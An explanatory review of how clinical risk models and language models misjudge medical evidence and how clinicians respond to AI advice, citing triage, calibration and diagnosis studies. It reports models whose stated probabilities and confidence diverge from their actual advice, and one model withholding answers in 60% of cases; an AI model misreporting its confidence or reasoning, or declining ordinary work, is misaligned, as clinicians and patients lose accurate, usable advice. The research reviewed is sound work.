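In the invented department, the correct one-input model gives cancer patients a 15% risk and everyone else 5%. If the software stops passing on the cancer code entirely, all 10,000 patients get 5%. The model then predicts 500 embolisms when there are 600, so the ratio of observed to predicted embolisms is 1.2 overall and 3.0 among cancer patients. A fault that begins while the model is in use may also show up as a sudden drop in the share of patients with a cancer code. If the fault was present from the first day, as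 SystmOne's may have been, there is no earlier period for comparison.

Values can be wrong even when every code is transferred correctly. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and Caruana and colleagues found no values between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the data had apparently replaced every rate in that range with a zero to mean "normal". If a hospital connected the model to its bedside monitors, a healthy patient's rate of 75 would be a value absent from the training data, and no data would support the risk the model assigned.

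An auditor can test for faults like the one in SystmOne by making up one test patient for every code that should count towards the score. The software calculates each patient's risk from the record, and the auditor then enters the same details by hand. The two scores should be identical. The test needs no outcome data or real patients, so a hospital can run it before the model goes live and again after each software update.

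## How language models misjudge clinical evidence

The effect of the word "cancer" on a language model's answer depends on the rest of the case description. The model splits the description into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through dozens of layers that adjust each one according to the others. "Has active cancer" should raise the probability of a blood clot, while "mother had cancer" or "scan ruled out cancer" should hardly change it. The model uses the same billions of parameters for every subject it can write about, so an auditor cannot look up a single weight for cancer.

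Looking inside the model helps only a little. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four older open models on short descriptions of 768 women, asking whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. In the largest model, feature attribution spread importance across tokens such as "glucose", "148" and "pedigree" in the first layer, gave a different pattern in a middle layer and showed almost nothing in the last. Yet a simple linear readout of the models' internal activity ranked the women's risk as well as conventional methods do, with an AUROC of about 0.83, so the models had the information but used it badly. When the prompt made a missed case or a false alarm more serious, the answers shifted as they should in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording.

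An auditor can still measure a risk factor's effect from outside the model by asking it for a probability twice, once with the cancer in the text and once without it, much as in a paired test of a conventional model. The result is only as reliable as the probabilities, which auditors commonly get in one of three ways.

### Stated numbers, token probabilities and repeated sampling

The simplest way to find out how likely a model considers an illness is to ask it for a probability. But the model generates that number as text, and it may not match what the model advises when asked what to do. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities that GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout gave in one conversation with the diagnoses they gave in another, across four diagnostic tasks. If the stated probability captured everything the model had inferred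 from the case, the diagnosis would add no information about who was ill. It did add information in all 16 combinations of task and model setting, though only a little for the stronger models. Knowing the diagnosis as well as the probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

A model's stated probabilities can also contradict each other. If 10% of breathless patients have cancer, and a model puts the risk of embolism at 15% for those with cancer and 5% for those without, it should give 6% for a breathless patient whose cancer status is unknown (0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 5%). The language models typically deviated from this rule by much more than a conventional statistical model did.

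Asking a model how confident it is works even worse. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026), 95.6% of the 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots missed.

A second method reads the probabilities that the model computes for each possible next token. If the answer must be "high" or "low", the auditor divides the probability of "high" by the sum of the probabilities of both words. Many users of a commercial service won't have access to these probabilities. The method also measures how likely a word is to come next, which depends on more than the patient. In the diabetes experiment, adding a sentence that treated both kinds of error as equally serious shifted every model's balance between missed cases and false alarms.

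Token probabilities can be badly calibrated too. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) used them to score ten candidate diagnoses per case. They grouped the predictions by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. The average gap ranged from 31 to 78 percentage points across seven open models. A 31-point gap could mean that a model is 90% confident but right 59% of the time. The scores also have to add up to 100% over the listed diagnoses, even if the patient has something else.

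The third method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. It works with any service, but it measures only how consistently the model answers, and a model can be consistently wrong. The share of runs that give a particular answer also depends on the format of the question. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, described the same asthma attack to GPT-5.2 in 50 runs. The model recommended emergency care in all 25 runs where it could answer freely, but in only 4 of the 25 where it had to choose a letter. The 4 out of 25 is also a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 35%.

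### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

That asthma experiment was part of a dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give the public advice about their health, including how urgently to see a doctor. Within weeks, OpenAI reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested ChatGPT Health days after its launch, when it ran on GPT-5-mini. They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They ran each of the resulting 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether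 care was hard to reach. The tool had to choose one of four levels, from staying at home to going to the emergency department, and could not ask questions. Three doctors had set the correct level from published guidelines, allowing two adjacent levels in borderline cases.

In clear emergencies, 33 of the tool's 64 responses (51.6%) advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department immediately. The tool also advised a doctor's visit for 65% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home.

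The 51.6% miss rate is based on only two illnesses. Ramaswamy and colleagues report that the tool missed the emergency in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When they later added stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool got all 128 responses right. One of the journal's reviewers also objected that the 16 experimental conditions mostly made no difference, so the 960 responses amounted to far fewer than 960 separate tests. The study is good evidence that the tool mishandled this asthma case, but it can't give a reliable miss rate for emergencies in general.

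The asthma answers seem to give a danger sign too little weight. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, could exhale at little more than 60% of their best rate, and had raised carbon dioxide in the blood. One response called the carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Weilnhammer and colleagues found a similar pattern in psychiatric emergencies, where the chatbots' explanations often described severe deterioration but justified waiting by the absence of suicidal intent or violence.

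A model's explanation can't prove which finding produced its advice, because the model generates the explanation as text too. Comparing the two versions of each case is more direct. Adding the measurements to the asthma case reduced misses only from 15 of 16 to 13 of 16. Adding blood results that confirmed ketoacidosis to the other case increased misses from 0 to 5 of 16. These numbers are small, but the abnormal results seem to have had little effect in the asthma case, and the reassuring values beside the abnormal ones may have done harm in the ketoacidosis case.

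Stated confidence was nearly as high for wrong answers (76.1% on average) as for correct ones (79.3%), and within the same vignette it did not predict which answers were right.

The remark that played down the symptoms had a statistically clear effect only in borderline cases. In these cases, the advice differed from the tool's baseline answer in 8 of 240 responses without the remark (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with it (13.3%). The study's statistical model, which allows for differences between cases, gives an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), compared with about 4.5 from the raw counts. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, so the evidence that the remark made the advice unstable is stronger than the evidence that it made the advice less cautious. Nearly all borderline answers stayed within the range that the doctors accepted. In the clear cases that needed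 care within two days, misses fell from 20 to 15 of 112 with the remark, which could be chance.

Irrelevant test results may also affect a model's responses. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message had no test results, and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. Other suicide cases showed no consistent pattern.

OpenAI told the British medical magazine Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continuously updates the model.

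### What the answer format changes

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested that objection, using cases they wrote themselves in their first experiment. On the asthma case, requiring models to choose a lettered option caused three of the five to fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 runs, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

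Their second experiment used the original study's 60 vignettes, without the added remarks and other variations. They presented the vignettes in four formats to six models, the newest being GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A doctor checked that the versions rewritten in a patient's own words kept the same facts and urgency.

| Wording of the message | Form of the answer | Within the accepted range, all cases | Under-triaged, four emergency vignettes |
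|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's own words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's own words | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Requiring a letter answer reduced the number of recorded misses here. In the version written in the patient's own words, the graders classified every free-text miss as "within 24 to 48 hours", although these answers typically told the patient to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. The graders, two language models, had to assign each conditional plan to one of four levels. Of all the free-text answers, 60% gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report.

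The critique shows that the miss rate depends heavily on the format, but it does not show that forced choice explains the original failures. The title of an earlier version attributed the failures to the format and "not model capability", a claim the team has since narrowed. The team did not test ChatGPT Health itself, which missed one of four of the same unmodified emergency vignettes in the original data.

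One case, an asthma patient who reported only symptoms, remained difficult in every format. The six models recommended the emergency department in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt and in at most 2 of 12 with the patient's own words. The doctor on the critics' team doubted that the emergency department was the only correct answer, so part of the disagreement is about the reference standard.

A model can also miss an emergency because its threshold for action is too high, even when its probability is right. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguished this error from a wrong probability by asking several models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Fable 5, for the probability of an emergency in one query and for advice in another. On the original clear cases, the stated probabilities ranked emergencies above other cases with AUROCs from 0.95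 to 0.99, though all 64 emergencies were again asthma or ketoacidosis.

The researchers then told the models how much worse a missed emergency was than an unnecessary visit. If it is five times worse, the threshold for sending a patient in should be odds of 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. At ratios of five or ten, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without sending more people in unnecessarily. Much of ChatGPT Health's failure may therefore have come from where it set its threshold. The threshold doesn't explain all of it, because the tool caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. The researchers could not rerun the version of the tool that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested.

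Other models have lower default thresholds. Without instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and raised false alarms in 12% to 28% of the other cases. The 15 chatbots in the psychiatric study missed 5.5% of emergencies, and 97% of their errors overstated the urgency.

### Revising an estimate as evidence changes

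During a hospital stay, a language model may have to estimate the same patient's risk several times, with its own earlier estimate in the prompt. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) studied how that earlier estimate affects the new one. Their sample was 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to estimate each patient's risk of ventilation within 24 hours. The model made estimates at up to four points during the first day, with and without its previous estimate in the prompt.

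Including the previous answer raised the estimates by 9.5 percentage points on average. It made 46% of them less accurate and 30% more accurate, and left the rest unchanged.

The researchers then kept the patient's data fixed and replaced the previous estimate with an invented one. Raising the invented estimate from 10% to 90% moved the new estimate by 26 points. When they repeated the experiment with predictions of whether the patient would need drugs that raise blood pressure, the shift was 24 points.

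Whether 26 points is too much depends on what the supplied number means. A true pre-test probability, based on information that the evidence doesn't contain, should have its full effect. Raising it from 10% to 90% adds 4.39 to the log-odds, so with the same evidence, the log-odds of the answer should also rise by 4.39. But an earlier estimate by the same model should hardly have moved the new one, because the prompt already summarized the measurements from the previous 24 hours and the old estimate added almost nothing about the patient.

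In another experiment the earlier estimate stayed fixed and the breathing measurements changed:

| Change in the evidence | Average rise when worsening | Average fall when improving |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 points | 11.7 points |
| Moderate | 30.9 points | 18.7 points |
| Strong | 45.2 points | 25.6 points |

Part of this difference arises because an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. After Zeng and Zhang divided each change in the estimate by the room available, the model still reacted more to worsening than to improvement when the evidence was moderate or strong, but slightly less when it was subtle. Worsening and improvement of the same size may not be equally informative, so the experiment doesn't show how large each response should have been. It does suggest that a high estimate could be slow to fall as a patient recovers.

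Instructions did not fix the problem. Telling the model to assess the current evidence first reduced the old estimate's influence by 1.4 points but did not improve accuracy. Warning it that the old estimate might be wrong slightly increased the average error. A rule that kept a revision only when the breathing measurements had clearly moved the same way made the revisions it kept more reliable, but it kept only 5.6% of the estimates made with the old one. On average, the rule was still no more accurate than the simplest remedy, leaving the old estimate out.

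Qwen3-8B was already a poor predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.54, barely above chance. Adding the earlier answer also increased the average error in seven other open models, though by only 0.4 points in the least affected. All eight models are far smaller and less capable than the leading models of 2026. The experiments with invented estimates and altered measurements used only Qwen3-8B.

### Early diagnoses, reordered findings and false leads

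Feng and colleagues built MedEVM, a benchmark that tests when a model commits to a diagnosis. It contains 1,050 published case reports, each split into about 26 findings. The model sees one finding at a time and must either wait or end the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses. Three language models marked the point at which the findings first singled out the correct diagnosis, and the researchers kept only the cases where all three agreed.

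Nine open models were prone to giving a diagnosis before they had sufficient evidence. Qwen3-8B did so in 99% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 25%. When models wrote out their reasoning first, the rate of early answers rose to between 94% and 99.7% in seven of them, and the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B fell from 73% to 37%. Blocking early answers until the evidence was sufficient raised accuracy in the affected cases by 30 to 48 percentage points. The models could often reach the right diagnosis but had answered before seeing the finding it depended on.

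Changing the order of the findings that came before the decisive one changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of cases. When models did not answer until the decisive finding had arrived, their probabilities for the ten diagnoses were nearly the same in both orders, but their final answers still often differed. An auditor who compared only the probabilities would have missed these differences in the answers.

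The researchers also inserted a misleading finding into 318 cases, in weak and strong versions. The strong version reduced accuracy by up to 27 points more than the weak one, and some of the effect remained after all the genuine findings had been presented.

Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model they tested, had the opposite problem. It answered early in only 11% of cases but gave no answer in 60%, so its accuracy was 34%. Reordering changed its outcome in 44.5% of cases. The researchers then added a program that retrieved reference material and checked the supporting evidence before allowing a diagnosis. Accuracy rose to 85%, and reordering changed only 3% of outcomes. Case reports favour unusual diseases, so these rates would not carry over directly to an ordinary clinic.

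In practice, a model may also have to request the findings. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 181 cases chosen because it could solve them when given all the information. It was right in 33% of cases after making three requests for information, and in 73.5% when it instead received three findings it had picked out after reading the complete case. Only 59% of its requests produced new information. If a model never requests information about cancer and the patient doesn't mention it, cancer has no effect on the estimate.

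### Tests an auditor can reuse

One of these studies tested Claude Fable 5, but none tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, which were among the leading models at the end of 2026. Hospitals therefore need to repeat the tests on the exact model and prompt they plan to use. Most of the tests need only written cases, not patient outcomes. They detect inconsistency, but a model can pass them all and still give every cancer patient half the correct probability.

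The auditor should first send each unaltered case several times, because answers vary even when nothing relevant changes. In MedEVM, the model's next response differed in 5% to 34% of comparisons between a version of a case with a repeated finding and one with irrelevant text. The auditor can attribute an effect to an edit only if it changes more answers than resending the unaltered case does. Testing many different illnesses is more useful than testing many versions of one, as the ChatGPT Health study showed.

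**Fix the evidence and vary the prior.** One version of this test changes a real base rate. Going from emergency patients without a referral to patients already in hospital or a nursing home, for example, raises the rate of pulmonary embolism from 7% to 24% in Geersing and colleagues' data, which multiplies the odds by 4.2. If the findings are equally informative in both places, a patient who gets 5% in the emergency department should get about 18% on the ward. The other version inserts an invented earlier estimate of 10% or 90%, based on nothing new. The auditor can then calculate

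influence of the earlier estimate = (log-odds after 90% − log-odds after 10%) / 4.39

A model that ignores the earlier estimate scores 0, and one that treats it as a true pre-test probability scores 1. Answers of 37% and 63% would give a score of 0.24.

The auditor can reorder the findings so that the cancer comes first, in the middle or last, with dates attached to keep the medical story the same. The auditor then compares the final advice as well as the probability across these versions.

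An auditor can test whether a model is swayed by a minimising remark by adding one to a case, such as "My sister thinks it's just a cold". A second version of the case should have a neutral remark of similar length, such as "My sister drove me here today", to separate the effect of the reassurance from that of the extra text. The auditor should count changes towards more and less urgent care separately. Suppose that in 60 different cases, the advice is less urgent with the reassuring remark than with the neutral one in 10 cases and more urgent in 2. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4% of the time. A normal but irrelevant blood result can be tested in the same way.

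Auditors should ask a model for the probability and the advice in separate, new conversations, and should request the advice both as a fixed choice and in free text. Suppose a cancer patient's correct risk of embolism is 15% and the hospital scans anyone whose risk is at least 5%. A model that gives 15% but advises against a scan is using the wrong threshold, and a clearer instruction may fix this. A model that gives 4% has misjudged the evidence, and lowering the threshold would only hide the error.

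## How clinicians respond to wrong estimates and their explanations

Hospitals often count on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes. In the invented emergency department, a doctor would have to see a 4% probability of embolism for a breathless patient with cancer, suspect that it is too low and order the scan anyway. An explanation of the model's output is supposed to make this easier, but it lists the factors the model used. The model hardly used the factors it under-weighted, so the doctor has to notice that they are missing from the explanation.

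Suppose the screen lists the three factors that raised the patient's log-odds most. A high D-dimer adds 0.9, an earlier clot 0.6 and a fast heart rate 0.4. The faulty model adds only 0.35 for active cancer, so cancer comes fourth and isn't listed. With its correct weight of 1.21, it would be at the top. The three listed factors are all real warning signs, so nothing about the list looks wrong.

The absence of an expected factor from a model's explanation is also weak evidence that the prediction is wrong. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, studied a model that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in injured patients. They asked 16 clinicians to name the most important information in each of ten cases and compared their answers with the model's explanations. In 29%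 of the responses, the explanation left out more than half of the factors the clinician had named, although the researchers had chosen only cases that the model got right. A doctor who overruled the model whenever an expected factor was missing would therefore overrule many correct predictions.

### Ranked factors, heat maps and written reasons

Models that work from patient records usually come with a ranked list of the factors behind each estimate. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses a prototype that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three largest contributors. The researchers produced each list with two methods. For one patient, the first method put the vital sign that had set off the alarm at the top, while the second left it out of the top three.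 The clinicians were not very concerned about such conflicts as long as the alert was right. Every alert in the exercise was right, but clinicians on a ward can't know in advance whether an alert is right. The interviews also suggested that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians are used to it, so clinicians may have stopped reading the list by the time an error appears.

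Some of what clinicians consider important is never recorded, so the model cannot use it and a list of the inputs that influenced a prediction cannot include it. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV care staff who had tried a mock-up with a ranked explanation. The staff said patients' social circumstances were central to their own judgments of risk.

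Explanations for images are usually heat maps, which colour the regions that most influenced the output. They do not show what the model detected in those regions. If the model misses an enlarged heart, the only clue is an uncoloured area. Language models generate written reasons, which are the easiest explanations to read but may not describe what produced the answer. Feature attribution, which produces the ranked lists and many of the heat maps, also has technical limits.

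Most studies of how clinicians use these explanations are small. The 31 studies reviewed in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence in diagnosis, and often took more mental effort to use. More trust is an improvement only when it is warranted, so the important experiments are those that include wrong predictions.

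### A biased model and its heat maps

Jabbour and colleagues (JAMA, 2023) ran the most direct test of whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was an underlying cause.

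All the clinicians first saw two cases without a model, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. They then saw six cases with a model's rating for each disease. The ratings came from a standard model in three cases and from a model trained to be biased in the other three. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. For the biased models, these highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

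| Model shown | Heat map | Change in accuracy from baseline (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The harm from a biased model was about four times the benefit from a standard one. Heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, or about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heat maps may have done nothing or may have recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss, but they are very unlikely to have recovered all of it.

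A heat map is hard to interpret. The clinician has to notice that the colour lies over bone, guess that the model is responding to the patient's age, and decide that age is a poor reason to favour pneumonia over the other diagnoses. Jabbour told the university that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and "what the explanation is communicating".

In the pneumonia example, the model gave age too much weight, which left a visible mark in the wrong place. A factor given too little weight leaves no mark, so it is probably harder to catch, although the experiment didn't test this.

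The clinicians also worked under artificial conditions. They could not examine the patient or order another test, and no one's health depended on their answers. Half of the model ratings they saw came from biased models, probably a far larger share than in a hospital. The experiment used only one kind of explanation, and half of the participants were 34 or younger. It gives good evidence that a biased model can mislead clinicians and that heat maps are not a reliable safeguard, but the 11.3-point figure would not apply directly to a hospital ward.

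### Do clinicians use the explanation at all?

An explanation may fail because clinicians misread it or because it hardly affects what they do. The latter seems more likely in an experiment on prescribing. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw some cases without advice, some with the doses that other doctors had chosen, some with doses suggested by an AI system, and some with the AI's doses and an explanation of which inputs mattered most.

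The AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour compared with no advice, and by 85 ml per hour when it came with an explanation. The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5, and a doctor's rating did not predict how closely they followed the explained suggestions. A hospital therefore can't learn whether explanations influence decisions by asking its staff if they find them useful. Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so this experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors, not whether it led to errors.

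Kyrimi and colleagues also tested whether an explanation changed clinicians' judgement. The clinicians assessed each case alone, then again with either the model's prediction or the prediction plus a written account of the evidence for and against it. The explanation did not increase their trust in the prediction, and their planned next steps stayed the same. They did rate coagulopathy as more likely in the patients who had it (p = 0.048), but no less likely in those who didn't. Every prediction was correct, so any movement towards the model counted as an improvement. The same movement towards a wrong prediction would be over-reliance if the clinician alone would have been right.

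The quality of an explanation can matter, at least for less experienced staff. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to set insulin doses for 40 cases and compared their answers with those of an expert panel. The average error was 1.14 units without help, 1.01 units with a suggested dose and 0.89 units with the dose and an explanation. The further improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The four junior clinicians improved significantly, while the four senior ones hardly changed. All eight repeated the same cases with increasing help, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the gain.

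In ten cases, He and colleagues kept the suggested dose but, without telling the clinicians, scrambled its explanation by attaching each contribution to the wrong input. The benefit shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. Their measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from worse dosing. The result comes from eight people and ten cases, so it is only weak evidence that the clinicians who gain most from a good explanation also lose most from a bad one.

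### Correct diagnoses that doctors gave up

An AI system can raise doctors' average accuracy while also leading them to abandon some correct diagnoses. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, measured both effects in an experiment where 109 physicians classified skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with advice from an AI system that explained its answers.

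| AI advice | Physician's first diagnosis | Kept it | Changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 795 | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 160 | 199 |
| Wrong | Right | 82 | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 131 | 19 |

The physicians were right in 66% of cases before the AI's advice and 73% after it. But when they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they gave up the correct diagnosis in 64 of 146 cases (44%). They also rejected 160 of the 359 pieces of advice that would have corrected them. Without explanations they had rejected 170, so explanations made only a small difference.

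Some of the 64 changes had nothing to do with the AI. The two readings were at least two weeks apart, and the physicians also changed 58 of the 853 correct diagnoses that the AI agreed with (7%, a much lower rate than 44%). Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations might have caused these 58 changes, but doctors also sometimes change their diagnosis when they read a difficult image twice.

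Errors among the 15 strongest physicians rose from 26 to 38 with the AI's advice, while errors among the 20 weakest fell from 145 to 99. If the researchers picked these groups by their accuracy on the first reading, as seems likely, both changes are probably exaggerated. People who do unusually well or badly once tend to score closer to average the next time, with or without an AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% when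 the suggestion was right to 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so these figures measure how readers respond to advice they think comes from an AI, not how often a real product misleads them.

### Advice from language models

Citations can make a language model's wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that searches medical texts and cites sources for its answers. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw the assistant's answers, judged whether each source supported them, and could change their own answers.

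The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct ones with wrong ones. Their response to a wrong answer from the assistant depended heavily on its citations. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. Seemingly supportive citations also helped them accept correct answers, which they adopted in 93 of 121 cases with such a citation and 17 of 50 without one.

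The physicians judged the citations themselves, so this is not a randomized comparison. Someone who already finds an answer persuasive may be more willing to see support for it in the source. The effect on wrong answers also comes from only 48 decisions. But the physicians had to examine every source before answering, which is more checking than they would likely have time for in a busy clinic. Even so, they changed 15 correct answers to wrong ones that seemed well supported.

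Training physicians to use AI does not stop its errors from harming their diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with serious errors inserted. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that the group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial did not compare trained physicians with untrained ones, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

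The clearest evidence that written explanations help comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, which all diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group had no help. The other three saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without help and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

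Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. Their other results only partly support this. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate, with 80% of diagnoses correct compared with 75% for the plain answer, so part of the benefit may come from better advice. The benefit remained after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although this removed many of the cases where advice could make a difference.

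The radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time when these came with step-by-step reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when they came as a plain answer, so the reasoning gave no obvious extra protection. They did worse with a list of five diagnoses, accepting the first entry in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

Explanations seem most useful to people with less expertise in the task. The junior clinicians in the insulin study fit this pattern, and Nagendran and colleagues cite a chest X-ray experiment in which explanations improved the accuracy of non-specialists but not of specialists. People with less expertise are also often the least able to tell when an explanation leaves something out.

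Doctors can also trust a language model too little. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial in which GPT-4 did well on its own, but access to it did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial, help from an AI improved diagnosis, but physicians using the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone. If a hospital warns its staff only about over-reliance, they may reject more good advice.

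### A trial in Nairobi clinics

In 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, a tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' notes as they type. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) explains that it shows a green signal when it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The tool ran on GPT-4o and cost about four US cents per patient. Vyonne Njeri, one of the clinicians, had attributed a four-month-old boy's fever and stuffy nose to a cold when a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect.

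*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of the tool with 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. The officers treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that didn't resolve.

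Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician did not. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which contributed 585 patients to the group without the tool and 90 to the group with it. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

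The notes did improve. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that they judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool. According to Devex, an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to clinics in the same network also found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Better notes may improve patients' health, but the trial was too small to show this.

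The trial also recorded what clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 918 of them as safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 284 cases. Since only 82 alerts were rated neutral or worse, most of the unjustified decisions must have involved sound advice. In this setting, clinicians ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice.

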